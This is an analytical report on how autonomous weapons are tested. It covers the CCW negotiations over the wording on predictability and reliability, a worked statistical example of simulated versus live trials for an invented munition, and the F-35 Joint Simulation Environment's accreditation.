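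Delegates also disagreed about how much predictability to require. Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what the standard was. It joined France, Australia and Japan in wanting "adequately" or "sufficiently" in front of the terms, and Britain wanted "sufficiently" before "predictable". No weapon is perfectly predictable, so a qualifier makes the requirement possible to meet, but it doesn't define how much predictability is enough, just as the Pentagon's phrase "acceptable levels" doesn't define how many unintended engagements are acceptable.

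### What the deletion changed

Utrecht's delegate had argued on 2 September that dropping the disputed paragraph would not remove its substance from the text. The delegate reasoned that being able to anticipate a weapon's effects essentially means that the weapon is predictable, and that other clauses on stable performance, testing and biased data covered reliability.

The argument is convincing for predictability but less so for reliability, since a commander can correctly anticipate that a weapon will often fail. The ban on indiscriminate weapons would presumably rule out the worst cases, but in many less extreme ones a clause on anticipated effects would ensure only that the commander knew the failure rate. A reliability requirement would also pressure the developer to reduce it.

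On 3 September the chair made a smaller edit that may matter more to users. He changed the clause on understanding so that states would ensure only that a weapon's capabilities and effects *can* be understood. He explained that understanding itself is difficult to ensure, which is true, since no government can guarantee what an operator remembers. But a state could satisfy the new wording with an accurate manual that nobody reads. The December draft put more weight on what users know. It also recommended training them to understand what a weapon can and cannot do in the circumstances where they are likely to use it. A state could check that understanding by questioning operators about the weapon's known failures before letting them launch it.

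States also disagreed over the wording of the testing clause. Australia wanted to restore "realistic" before "simulations", saying that realistic simulations help to give confidence in a system and inform human judgement. Mexico said tests must reflect the unpredictability of real combat, and Ukraine said simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain proposed requiring simulation only "when necessary", since other methods might establish a weapon's expected performance. That seems right for a simple weapon whose faults show up in a few dozen live firings, though it would be harder to defend for a weapon with rare but lethal errors.

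The word "variable" had disappeared too. Utrecht's delegate warned that without it a state could test a weapon in a narrow range of environments that did not reflect its actual use, and suggested "representative and anticipated" environments. Mexico was willing to accept "representativeness", a term the ICRC had proposed. Representativeness is a better standard than realism alone because it also covers which situations the testers include and how often they include them.

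### What each side expects from testing

The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. It regards testing as one of the conditions for meaningful human control. In its view, tests must show that a weapon's targeting functions are adequately predictable and reliable in varied surroundings, and a state must not use a weapon whose effects its users cannot anticipate and limit.

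The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, however well the weapons performed in tests. Its working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike. A simulator can measure how often a munition mistakes a bus for a tank, but it cannot determine whether a correctly identified bus will still be a lawful target when the munition arrives, because that depends on how people use the bus. The ICRC has a similar worry about weapons aimed at people, since a fighter may be wounded or trying to surrender. A system might learn to recognise some of these cases, but the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which the risk of attacking such people would not be significant.

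The United States and Russia oppose new binding rules and argue that existing law is sufficient, according to a Reuters story from March carried by ThePrint. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that in 2021 the US had already proposed spending two years on a non-binding code of conduct rather than a treaty, but the proposal received little support. The Pentagon intends testing to give its own officials "sufficient confidence" in a weapon. Russia told the preparatory committee in September that it saw no convincing case for extra restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that the law of war tries to prevent.

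A reasonable argument for leaving testing standards to national authorities is that they know their own weapons and can set a different threshold for each. Britain thought voluntary exchanges about legal reviews could still build international confidence in each state's standards. But outsiders would have to take a government's word for how demanding its tests were. Austria warned that many different national approaches could undermine the law itself. Türkiye, which also opposes a binding instrument, wants the Geneva text to remain a record of where states agree.

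A large group of states wants binding limits. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 that have expressed general support for a binding instrument. A partly overlapping group of 76 supported negotiating on the basis of the experts' text, as it stood before the final week's cuts. Of those 76, 70 are parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members, but a majority is not enough under the consensus rule. (Automated Decision Research is the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, so it has a stake in the total, though it publishes its list of states.)

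States in this group expect testing to support binding legal obligations. Mexico described predictability, explainability and traceability as foundations for meaningful human control and accountability. Panama considered the requirements on reviews and testing essential for compliance with the law of war, and Peru wanted the final text to keep predictability and reliability. If a treaty contained those requirements, a government that fielded a weapon after poor tests could be in breach, even if its own officials had been satisfied.

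Campaigners are more doubtful about what simulation can show. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the experts in March, warned that realistic simulations can indicate only how "simpler, deterministic" weapons will behave, and that more complex ones could not be reliably tested this way. Simplicity and determinism are separate properties, though the statement treats them as one. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, but a deterministic image classifier can still respond to a billion images in ways that nobody can work out in advance. Testers can also measure the failure rate of a system with some randomness by running it many times. The greater difficulty is that they may not know which situations will make a complex weapon fail.

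### Proposals without legal force

The most detailed proposals on simulation come from outside the formal talks. In December 2024, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed 22 model practices for testing military AI after nearly two years of unofficial dialogue. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the project. Former officials took part in earlier meetings, but the practices do not bind any government.

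The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), says test plans should specify when and how far a military will rely on simulation, and how it will validate that testing. This matters especially for systems that enemies are likely to deceive or disable. The plans should also state how faithfully the simulation needs to reproduce a system's behaviour. The experts' December draft, however, called for "realistic" simulations without saying how to establish that they were realistic. Putting the validation method in the plan also makes it harder for a programme to accept a doubtful simulator later because its results are welcome.

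The practices also address a shortage of data. Militaries have few chances to photograph enemy equipment, and enemies try to prevent it, so testers may have to supplement real data with synthetic data. If engineers trained a classifier on 40 photographs of an enemy tank, and testers build their simulated tanks from the same 40, the classifier will probably do well in simulation even if the photographs all show an outdated version. The practices call for measures to track where data came from, which would make the overlap easier to notice. They also recommend testing under real-world conditions, so a military following them would not rely on simulation alone.

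Several practices concern the people who will use the results. Plans should include how testers will communicate their findings to everyone with a relevant role, and should support informed oversight by the commanders responsible for deployment. Testers should find out how well operators can supervise the system under operational conditions, and test it again before the military sends it to a different environment. The evidence should be sufficient for legal review. For systems that include generative AI, developers must specify "negligible limits" on errors, for which the practices give no figure, and assess the system against them.

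Where national security allows, states should also consider publishing their criteria for deciding how rigorous a test must be. This would partly answer the complaint that outsiders have to take each government's word, without exposing a particular weapon's weaknesses.

The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body initiated by the Dutch government, published non-binding recommendations titled *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. Their central idea is that militaries should build legal and ethical requirements into AI systems from the design stage onwards. The model practices similarly call for developers to plan for testing from the beginning. This is practical because a way to record what a munition's sensor detected may be expensive to add after a mistaken attack.

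### The November conference

Before the CCW's parties met in Geneva in November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which drew on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan and it failed.

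After five days of talks, the parties agreed early on 21 November to give a group of governmental experts two more years to develop an instrument. They chose the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", as the conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts may recommend the instrument's legal status, and one option is a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported. The ICRC regretted that the agreement gave no immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

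The dispute over testing therefore continues. The September report recommended that the conference endorse its elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so states can still try to restore the references to predictability and reliability, or to remove more of the text. They also have to settle how closely simulations must match the conditions of use, who checks that they do, and whether a government must ensure that operators understand a weapon or only give them the means to understand it. If a binding protocol restored the July wording, its parties would still have to decide how many wrong attacks an "adequately" reliable weapon may make.

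## How far simulated trials support a failure rate: a worked example

Even if governments agreed on how many wrong attacks an "adequately" reliable weapon may make, testers would still have to show that a particular weapon met the standard. This section uses an invented munition, with invented figures throughout, to illustrate how far simulation can help them do so. The munition flies to an area, searches the ground with an infrared camera, and dives on the first vehicle that its image classifier identifies as a tank, which here means any armoured vehicle. To keep the arithmetic simple, every flight ends in an attack, and a failure is an attack on anything except a tank.

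### What 3,000 clean flights prove

Testers fly the munition 3,000 times in simulation, over open country in clear weather, and it never fails. Its failure rate could still be above zero, because a munition that fails on average once in 10,000 flights would complete 3,000 flights without a failure about three times out of four.

To turn a clean record into an upper limit, statisticians ask how high the failure rate could be before such a record became implausible. If the chance of failure on each flight is p, the chance of a clean flight is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

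(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 3,000 simulated flights without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. A munition with a higher failure rate would have had less than one chance in 20 of a clean record. After 30 live firings without a failure, the limit is about 10 per cent. A munition that attacks the wrong thing on one firing in 20 would still have a 21 per cent chance of getting through all 30. One failure in the 3,000 flights would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent, and two would raise it to about 0.21 per cent.

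The formula assumes that the flights are independent. Suppose the testers built 100 landscapes and flew over each 30 times from slightly different directions. If failures depend mainly on what is in the landscape, such as an oddly shaped tractor, the 30 flights over the same landscape will tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case the testers have the equivalent of 100 independent results instead of 3,000, and the limit is 3 per cent.

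The count also starts again from zero if the munition fails on flight 2,000 and engineers retrain its classifier. The new version should be tested on new scenes as well, because the engineers have already adjusted it to the scene where the old one failed.

### Errors that more runs cannot find

Now suppose the simulator's vehicles don't raise dust, and nobody has noticed this fault. On a real dirt track in summer, a heavy lorry throws up a cloud that hides its wheels, and the classifier relies on wheels to tell a lorry from a tank. The munition meets such a lorry on 2 per cent of real flights and attacks it half the time, so its real failure rate is at least 1 per cent.

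The testers could respond to doubts by running the simulation 3 million times. If none of the simulated flights failed, the formula would give an upper limit of one failure in a million flights, which is 10,000 times lower than the real rate. Extra runs reduce the uncertainty about the simulated failure rate, but not about how much it differs from the real rate.

Live firings could reveal the dust problem, but 30 would probably be too few. Even if the traffic on the test range matched the traffic in the war, there would be a 55 per cent chance that none of the 30 flights met a lorry in a dust cloud, and a 74 per cent chance that dust caused no failure. The chance of missing the problem is higher on a real range, because there is usually no lorry on the track unless a tester thought to put one there.

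### What live flights can repair

Testers can learn more from live flights by pairing them with simulated ones. They record the weather, the terrain and the position of every vehicle during a live flight, recreate the flight in the simulator, and compare the two.

If they compare only the outcomes, they gain very little. If all thirty pairs had the same outcome, then by the same formula simulation and reality would disagree on at most about 10 per cent of flights. Adding that to the simulated limit of 0.1 per cent gives a limit no better than the one from the live firings alone.

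Comparing measurements taken during the flight is much more useful, because every flight produces them, whether or not it ends in a failure. Suppose the simulated munition first detects tanks, on average, 0.4 kilometres farther away than the real one. If the difference typically varies by about 0.3 kilometres from pair to pair, 30 pairs are enough to place the average between roughly 0.3 and 0.5 kilometres. The engineers then know that the simulator has a consistent error and may be able to trace it to a model of haze that makes the air too clear.

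The testers should set aside some of the 30 flights before correcting the haze model. If they adjust the model until it matches all 30, it matches partly because they adjusted it to. They have better grounds for believing it if they adjust it on 20 flights and it then predicts the other 10. Even then, the correction applies only to the kind of haze found on the range, and using it for smoke or freezing fog is a guess. Officials who accredit a simulator have to decide how far to rely on such guesses.

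Paired flights can help testers correct common errors that show up in their measurements. They are unlikely to reveal rare errors, and they cannot reveal errors that depend on conditions missing from the test range.

Testers can get more live data by flying the camera and classifier on a reusable aircraft with no warhead. The aircraft can pass over ordinary farmland with real traffic and record what the munition would have attacked. After a summer, the testers might have footage of 3,000 lorries and tractors, including plenty in clouds of dust. But the footage would show hardly any enemy tanks, and no enemy would have been trying to fool the camera.

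### Easy scenes and hard scenes

The 3,000 clean flights were all over open country. The testers next fly the munition 1,000 times over villages, with smoke, burning vehicles and a lot of civilian traffic, and it attacks the wrong thing 50 times, a failure rate of 5 per cent in hard scenes. For easy scenes, the cautious figure is the upper limit of 0.1 per cent.

The munition's overall failure rate depends on how often it meets each kind of scene. If 95 per cent of flights are easy and 5 per cent are hard, the rate is

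0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.345%,

or about one failure in 290 flights. If half the flights are hard, the rate is 2.55 per cent, or about one in 39. The munition is exactly the same in both cases. A commander who had only the first figure, and whose war had moved from the plains into the villages, would be expecting about a seventh of the failures that actually occur.

An enemy who notices that the munition does worse in villages can cause this change by parking tanks between houses, even without understanding the classifier.

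The remedy, as with jamming and the anti-radar munition, is a separate rate for each kind of scene. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) describes the usual method in US defence testing. Testers list the factors that may affect the result, choose levels for each, and tag every result with the levels that applied. The paper is about language models that answer questions from documents, but the method works equally well for a munition. If every flight is tagged for terrain, smoke and traffic, an analyst can recalculate the overall rate whenever the mix of these conditions in the war changes, without repeating any flights.

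Testing in the proportions expected in combat is also wasteful. With a 95/5 mix, only 150 of 3,000 flights would be in hard scenes. Those flights would produce perhaps seven or eight failures, so the true rate in hard scenes could plausibly be from 2 to 10 per cent. By flying 1,000 hard scenes and weighting the results afterwards, the testers narrow that range to about 4 to 6.5 per cent.

Testers can divide the scenes only so finely. Six factors with four levels each give 4,096 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 0.1 per cent in every one would take about 12 million clean flights, which might be possible on a large computer cluster but certainly isn't on a range. O'Brien warns that the number of factors quickly becomes infeasible to test even in a simple system, so testers have to choose which ones matter, and there will be no tag for a factor nobody thinks of, such as dust.

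### When few of the vehicles are tanks

The share of vehicles that are tanks also has a large effect on the failure rate. Suppose the classifier correctly identifies 95 per cent of tanks and wrongly identifies 1 per cent of other vehicles as tanks. Those look like good figures. This is what happens when the munition examines 12,000 vehicles in three different places:

| | Half are tanks | One in six is a tank | One in 100 is a tank |
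|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks present | 6,000 | 2,000 | 120 |
| Tanks identified as tanks | 5,700 | 1,900 | 114 |
| Other vehicles identified as tanks | 60 | 100 | 119 |
| Share of identified vehicles that really are tanks | 99% | 95% | 49% |

When one vehicle in 100 is a tank, about half of the vehicles that the munition identifies as tanks are something else. The classifier still misidentifies only 1 per cent of other vehicles as tanks, but there are so many cars, vans and tractors that these errors are about as numerous as the tanks.

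Since the munition attacks the first vehicle it identifies as a tank, its failure rate is the share of these identifications that are wrong. This classifier would produce the 5 per cent failure rate found in the villages if one vehicle in six were a tank. The villages might therefore be hard because they contain more civilian traffic, not because of the smoke. The testers could check this by removing the smoke and leaving the traffic.

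A designer who wants to test whether a munition can find tanks will naturally fill the simulated scenes with tanks. If a commander then sends the munition to look for a few straggling tanks on a busy road, a far higher share of its attacks will be wrong than the tests suggested.

To keep wrong attacks at 1 per cent of all attacks when one vehicle in 100 is a tank, the engineers would have to cut the classifier's false alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. To demonstrate that rate, they would have to test the classifier on about 30,000 vehicles without a false alarm. It would be easier for the commander to use the munition only where most of the vehicles are likely to be tanks.

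### Testing for very rare failures

Engineers in other fields have done the same calculation for much stricter standards. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered computer systems whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A system exactly at that limit would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of about 114 years to see one failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

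Fixing bugs during testing does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, extrapolated from an earlier experiment that tracked how programs improved as programmers removed bugs. One program would have needed 23 corrections to meet the standard. Finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years of testing, because the remaining bugs show up so rarely.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the above formula for a clean record to self-driving cars. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. If the cars did have fatal crashes, but at a rate 20 per cent lower than human drivers, showing that they were safer would take about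 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet.

Others have objected that these totals depend on what the testers count. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, which would take only about a million miles. He pointed out that seat belts and airbags will keep preventing crashes from becoming fatal whoever is driving. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, used a different criterion for fatal crashes and found that a few million miles would typically be enough in the United States and China, but that Sweden would need 1.9 billion because its roads are very safe.

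Bishop's idea could help with the munition if testers counted near misses, such as flights on which the classifier almost identified a tractor as a tank. Near misses would be much more common than wrong attacks, so a few hundred flights might be enough to compare two versions of the software. But to estimate a failure rate, testers would have to know how often near misses lead to wrong attacks, and that proportion might change in combat. They would also have to recognise the near misses, and there may be no warning if the classifier is completely confident that a lorry in a dust cloud is a tank.

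Running simulations on many computers removes the waiting time that worried Butler and Finelli. If a flight lasts half an hour and 10,000 computers each simulate one at normal speed, they can complete 3 million flights in about six days. If none failed, that would be enough to support a limit of one failure in a million flights. But the result would depend on the simulator being right about events that happen once in a million flights, and no programme of live firings could check that.

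Another apparent shortcut, attacking only when two classifiers both identify a tank, relies on the two making their mistakes independently. If they do, and each has a 1 per cent false alarm rate, both will be wrong about the same vehicle only once in 10,000 times, which is the rate the munition needs on a busy road. Butler and Finelli explain why nobody should assume this independence. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs could easily do the same. If both rely on wheels, for example, the dust will cause both to misidentify the same vehicle.

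Testers could at least measure how often the munition's two classifiers are wrong together, since 30,000 vehicles is a manageable number, but they could not do the same for a standard of one in a billion. Butler and Finelli give the example of program versions that fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than they would if their failures were independent. Testers could run these versions for 100 years and probably never see them fail together. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

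A limit of one failure in 1,000 flights is modest in this sense, so testing can support it. Whether it is good enough depends on how many munitions an army launches. At that rate, an army that launched 20,000 could expect up to 20 wrong attacks, assuming the flights were all in easy scenes and the simulator was accurate.

### Evidence that does not come from counting

Counting failures uses no information about how the munition works, but engineers can also examine its software. Suppose the munition has a fence, a short program that compares its position with the boundary of the assigned area and blocks any dive outside it. Engineers may be able to prove mathematically that the program never permits such a dive, whatever position it receives. No number of test flights could establish this. The proof would not cover jamming that gives the program a wrong position, so the navigation still needs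 testing.

Proofs like this are practical only for software designed with them in mind. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend using few interacting components that fail in simple ways. A fence that runs separately from the classifier fits that advice, but the classifier doesn't because it has millions of learned parameters.

An assurance case is a way of putting different kinds of evidence together. It has three parts: a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and an argument for why evidence gathered under test conditions supports a claim about the system in use. For the munition, it might look like this:

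- Claim: over open country, in clear weather and where most vehicles are tanks, the munition attacks the wrong thing on fewer than one flight in 100.
- Evidence: 3,000 clean simulated flights, 30 paired live flights, camera footage of 3,000 real lorries and tractors, and the proof for the fence.
- Argument: the classifier depends on a vehicle's heat, outline and wheels; the simulator reproduces these accurately enough; and the live flights and footage would have revealed any common error.

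Making the argument might expose the dust problem. To defend the claim that the simulator reproduces wheels accurately, somebody has to ask what can hide a wheel. Mud, long grass and dust are fairly obvious answers, and the testers could then drive a few lorries along a dry track and check how the classifier classifies them. That would take an afternoon and could reveal an error that had not shown up in 3 million simulated flights.

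However, it works only if someone asks the right question, and the people who write an assurance case usually want the weapon approved, so they may stop looking once the argument seems convincing. An independent reviewer who tries to refute the argument is a useful safeguard. Even a good case does not produce a number as definite as 3/n. The claim above allows a failure rate ten times the simulated limit, to leave room for errors in the simulator, but the factor of ten is a judgement.

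In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined how well current test methods support such arguments. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and identified eight underlying assumptions about the system under test. They focused on AI agents that help run military headquarters by choosing their own sources, remembering earlier work and delegating tasks to other agents. They concluded that such agents weaken all eight assumptions, so a system can pass every required test without the results justifying confidence in how it will behave in the field.

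They exclude rule-based systems and classical machine learning, which would cover most existing munitions, so their conclusion does not directly apply here. But the assumptions are part of the test methods, and testers use many of the same methods on weapons. The right-hand column below applies these assumptions to the invented munition.

| Assumption | Does it hold for the munition? |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide the system's behaviour into classes and sample each one | Yes for its few possible actions, no for the ways it might misread an image |
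| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Only partly, since nobody can list every scene |
| The set of connected systems stays fixed | Yes if it flies alone, no if other drones start sending it targets |
| Repeated trials are independent and the system stays stable | Yes if the software is fixed and the scenes vary enough |
| Test evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | No, since the enemy or the season can change while the software stays the same |
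| The objective stays fixed | Yes, it has only one |
| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Only partly, since jamming can upset the navigation and the fence together |
| A person can supervise the system and intervene in time | No, if nobody can recall it after launch |

The munition does better on this list than a headquarters agent would, mainly because it has one task and does not learn in flight. It does worst on the inputs and on how long the evidence stays valid. A future munition that chose its own search area, or shared what it had learned with others, would do worse.

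Richard and colleagues based their findings on published documents and a dozen interviews. They did not test any systems, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps. They recommend replacing broad claims with narrow ones about a stated role and stated conditions, as developers of self-driving cars do when they specify the roads, speeds and weather a car can handle. They admit that this is harder to do when there is an enemy.

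They also recommend stating when evidence expires and who is responsible for it. For the munition, the approval might lapse at the first snow, which changes how vehicles look in infrared, or as soon as the enemy starts covering lorries with netting. A named officer would have to watch for these changes and stop further launches until the testers had flown the munition in the new conditions.

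## The F-35 simulator: checking a simulation against flight

The F-35 programme and the US Navy spent eight years preparing a combat simulator for one set of trials. The Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), at the Patuxent River naval air station in Maryland, put real pilots in simulated F-35s against a simulated enemy. Although the F-35 is a piloted fighter, its testers, like testers of autonomous weapons, could not stage the battles they most needed to know about.

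### Why the test ranges were not enough

The F-35's initial operational test began in January 2018, in cold weather. Schmidt (2024), then head of the Pentagon's test office, told a House subcommittee that the full test included 89 open-air mission trials and 75 live weapon events. Some missions involved eight F-35s at once.

On the ranges, emulators imitated the radar transmissions of enemy air defences. According to the test office, DOT&E, there were 16 emulators in all. Between August 2019 and April 2020, the programme upgraded 13 of them and moved them from Nevada for four trials off the coast of California. A major power defending its own territory would probably have many more radars, some newer than any the emulators could imitate, as well as fighters and jammers.

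Even an open-air trial is partly a simulation. No one fires live weapons at the pilots, so a computer uses data from instruments on the aircraft and the ground to work out whether each shot would have hit, and aircraft judged to have been shot down leave the fight. The ranges are too small for the newest long-range weapons, and using some capabilities in the open would risk exposing their signals to foreign listeners, who could record them.

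Testers also struggled to get enough aircraft into the air. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group critical of the F-35, obtained a heavily redacted copy of the final test report. POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* quotes a passage on the difficulty of launching four F-35s of the same variant together. The shortage invalidated some trials, and testers sometimes had to redesign and refly them.

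By 2020 the test office had concluded that it could evaluate the F-35 adequately only in the JSE or in an actual war against a comparable enemy. The office required 64 simulated trials, 42 per cent of all the mission trials in the test. In 11 of them the F-35s defended against enemy aircraft, and in 22 against cruise missiles. The other 31 combined fighting enemy aircraft, striking targets on the ground and destroying air defences. The simulator could supply modern threats in realistic numbers, and people could fly enemy aircraft from its "red" cockpits. Testers could also repeat a scenario with the same weather and enemy positions, without waiting for spare parts.

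### Building the simulator

Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, was originally responsible for the simulator, then called VSim. An early report by DOT&E warned of a significant risk that the programme would fail to show that VSim represented the aircraft faithfully. In 2015 the F-35 programme office moved the work from the company to a government team at Patuxent River.

The team had to combine several kinds of model and make them work together in real time, with pilots in the simulator's cockpits. Lockheed Martin supplied the "F-35 In-A-Box", a digital model of the aircraft and its mission systems that runs a version of the aircraft's software. Other models represented friendly and enemy weapons, enemy radars, terrain and the atmosphere.

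This took much longer than expected:

| Date of forecast | Expected date |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Simulator complete in 2017 |
| 2020 | Trials in mid-to-late 2021 |
| 2021 | No official estimate |
| 2022 | Trials complete by the end of August 2023 |
| Actual result | Trials complete on 21 September 2023 |

In 2021, the test office's yearly chapter on the aircraft, DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, attributed delays to the government team, which had underestimated the work needed to integrate and accredit such a complex simulation. Independent reviewers from Johns Hopkins, Carnegie Mellon and Georgia Tech had concluded that May that the team needed more money and people. The pandemic caused further delays. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the manufacturer had built more than 900 F-35s by the time the trials ended, although the programme was still officially in low-rate production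 because the test was unfinished.

### From flight data to accreditation

The validation team compared the simulator with flight-test data at two levels, starting with individual components. For a radar model, this could mean pairing real and simulated flights, as in the worked example, and comparing the distances at which the radar detects another aircraft. The team put the evidence for each component in a package for the officials responsible for accreditation. DOT&E reported that in October 2022 those officials rated 74 per cent of the packages as likely to be good enough, and that the team was still working on the rest.

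The team then checked whether the models interacted correctly. A radar model and a jammer model can each match the data but still interact wrongly, for instance if the jammer model sends a signal in a form that the radar model ignores. The simulated radar would then be unaffected by jamming that would blind a real one. The test office expected this stage to reveal new faults, and warned that fixing them and redoing the analysis could delay the trials.

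The team ranked faults by whether they would make a trial invalid. By late October 2022, its list of faults to fix before testing was down to two. Many less serious faults remained, and when the trials began in September 2023, the simulator still had 65 deficiencies against its requirements. According to DOT&E, the affected areas included the aircraft model, the battlespace, and the models of enemy and friendly systems.

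Several groups had to agree before the trials could go ahead. The military services' operational test agencies recommended accreditation. The F-35 Executive Committee granted it on 1 September, "with limitations", for the initial operational test only. The programme office certified that the simulator was ready, and the test office examined the measures for coping with the 65 deficiencies, judged that the testing would be adequate, and approved the trials. It was useful to have this last check, because the programme office had been waiting six years for the simulator and had every reason to call it ready. (The test office had not yet lost half its staff.)

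The pilots then completed all 64 trials within three weeks. AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre, noted that Australian and British officers had filled key leadership positions.

The number of trials, 64, was small for a simulator because pilots can fly only in real time. By the formula in the previous section, even 64 trials without a failure would have supported an upper limit of only about 5 per cent on the failure rate. The trials were better suited to testing whether a formation of F-35s could fight its way through a dense defence than to finding rare faults.

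### Enemy systems that nobody could measure

Flight tests can show whether the simulated F-35 behaves like a real one, but they can't validate the model of an enemy radar that American pilots have never flown against. Even if the United States has recorded the radar's signals or studied an older version, much of the model has to be based on what intelligence analysts believe. When the analysts validate it, they are largely confirming that it agrees with their own knowledge. A military may also keep some radar modes switched off until a war starts so that nobody can record them.

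A simple example shows how much an error might matter. Other things being equal, the distance R at which a radar can detect an aircraft depends on its transmitted power P and the aircraft's radar cross-section σ, a measure of how strongly the aircraft reflects the signal:

R ∝ ⁴√(P × σ)

Suppose, using invented figures, that analysts believe a radar can detect an F-35 at 50 kilometres, so pilots in the simulator learn to release their weapons at 55. If the real radar is twice as powerful as the analysts think, it detects the aircraft at about 59 kilometres. The tactic works every time in the simulator, but in combat it puts the pilots about four kilometres inside the radar's range.

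The fourth root keeps this error fairly small. Errors about how the enemy uses its equipment could be much larger. If the simulated radars work separately while the real ones share what they detect, pilots might learn to slip between two radars that in reality would be tracking them together.

The aircraft and the simulator can also have the same mistakes. The F-35 uses mission data files to recognise enemy signals. If these files and the simulator's threat models are based on the same intelligence, the aircraft will correctly identify a simulated radar even when that intelligence is wrong about the real one. In 2020 the test office reported that the laboratory preparing the files lacked the equipment to test them fully under realistic conditions.

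The test office has not published the limitations attached to the accreditation or explained how testers allowed for doubtful intelligence. In its 2023 account, it says only that it assessed the mitigations. This secrecy may be justified, because an enemy could learn what the United States doesn't know from a list of the weakest threat models. But outsiders cannot tell whether testers varied the uncertain figures or just used the analysts' best estimates.

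The better method would be to fly the same scenario with the radar at half its estimated power, at the estimate and at double, and report how the result changed. If the F-35s won at all three settings, the uncertainty about power wouldn't matter much. If they won only at the lower settings, commanders would need to know that. With only sixty-four trials, testers could repeat few scenarios this way. They could first run many simulations with computer-controlled pilots to find the assumptions that affect the outcome most, and then use the real pilots' time to test those.

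Other programmes have the same problem. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, DOT&E's 2025 review of test infrastructure, found that rival powers were developing weapons faster than the Pentagon was developing validated, high-fidelity models. Recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. The review also called for more aircraft, weapons and emitters in the JSE, so that it could represent the first night of a war against a major power.

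### Secret results and an ageing model

The test office sent its final report to the Pentagon's leaders and Congress in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March. In the *Director's Introduction* to DOT&E's next annual report, acting director Raymond O'Toole wrote that the JSE had made adequate testing of the F-35 possible. He was judging the test rather than the aircraft, and the findings on how well the F-35 fights are classified. The overall conclusions are blacked out in POGO's copy of the final report.

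According to POGO, the aircraft's stealth did not meet the standard in any of the test's F-35A sorties or in 80 per cent of its F-35B sorties, but it did in all the F-35C sorties. It isn't public whether the simulated aircraft had the stealth of the design or of the aircraft that flew. In the radar example, if the aircraft's cross-section were also twice the modelled value, the detection distance would rise from 59 to about 71 kilometres.

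The simulator's software was also old. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the 2025 chapter on the aircraft, lists the version used in the 2023 trials as 30S02. Judging by the numbering, this corresponds to software that testers flew on real aircraft in 2018 and 2019. Squadrons had been receiving version 30R07 since May 2022. Using old software was defensible because it let testers combine the simulated trials with the earlier open-air ones, but the trials were not direct evidence about the software that many pilots were flying by then. The test office assessed later upgrades in a separate annex.

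New versions can break functions that worked in old ones. In fiscal 2025, testers wrote 17 deficiency reports about the next version, 30R08, many of them for this kind of fault. To test this version in the JSE, the programme needs a new aircraft model and new validation. Integration began in August 2024, and officials planned formal accreditation for early fiscal 2027, more than two years later. The programme had contracted for only one further aircraft model after the one due in 2026, which the test office called unacceptable.

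The Air Force planned to open a second site at Nellis, in Nevada, with up to 12 F-35 cockpits running the software version used in the 2023 trials. The site is for training as well as testing, so pilots there could learn habits suited to software that their aircraft no longer use.

### Digital twins and test ranges

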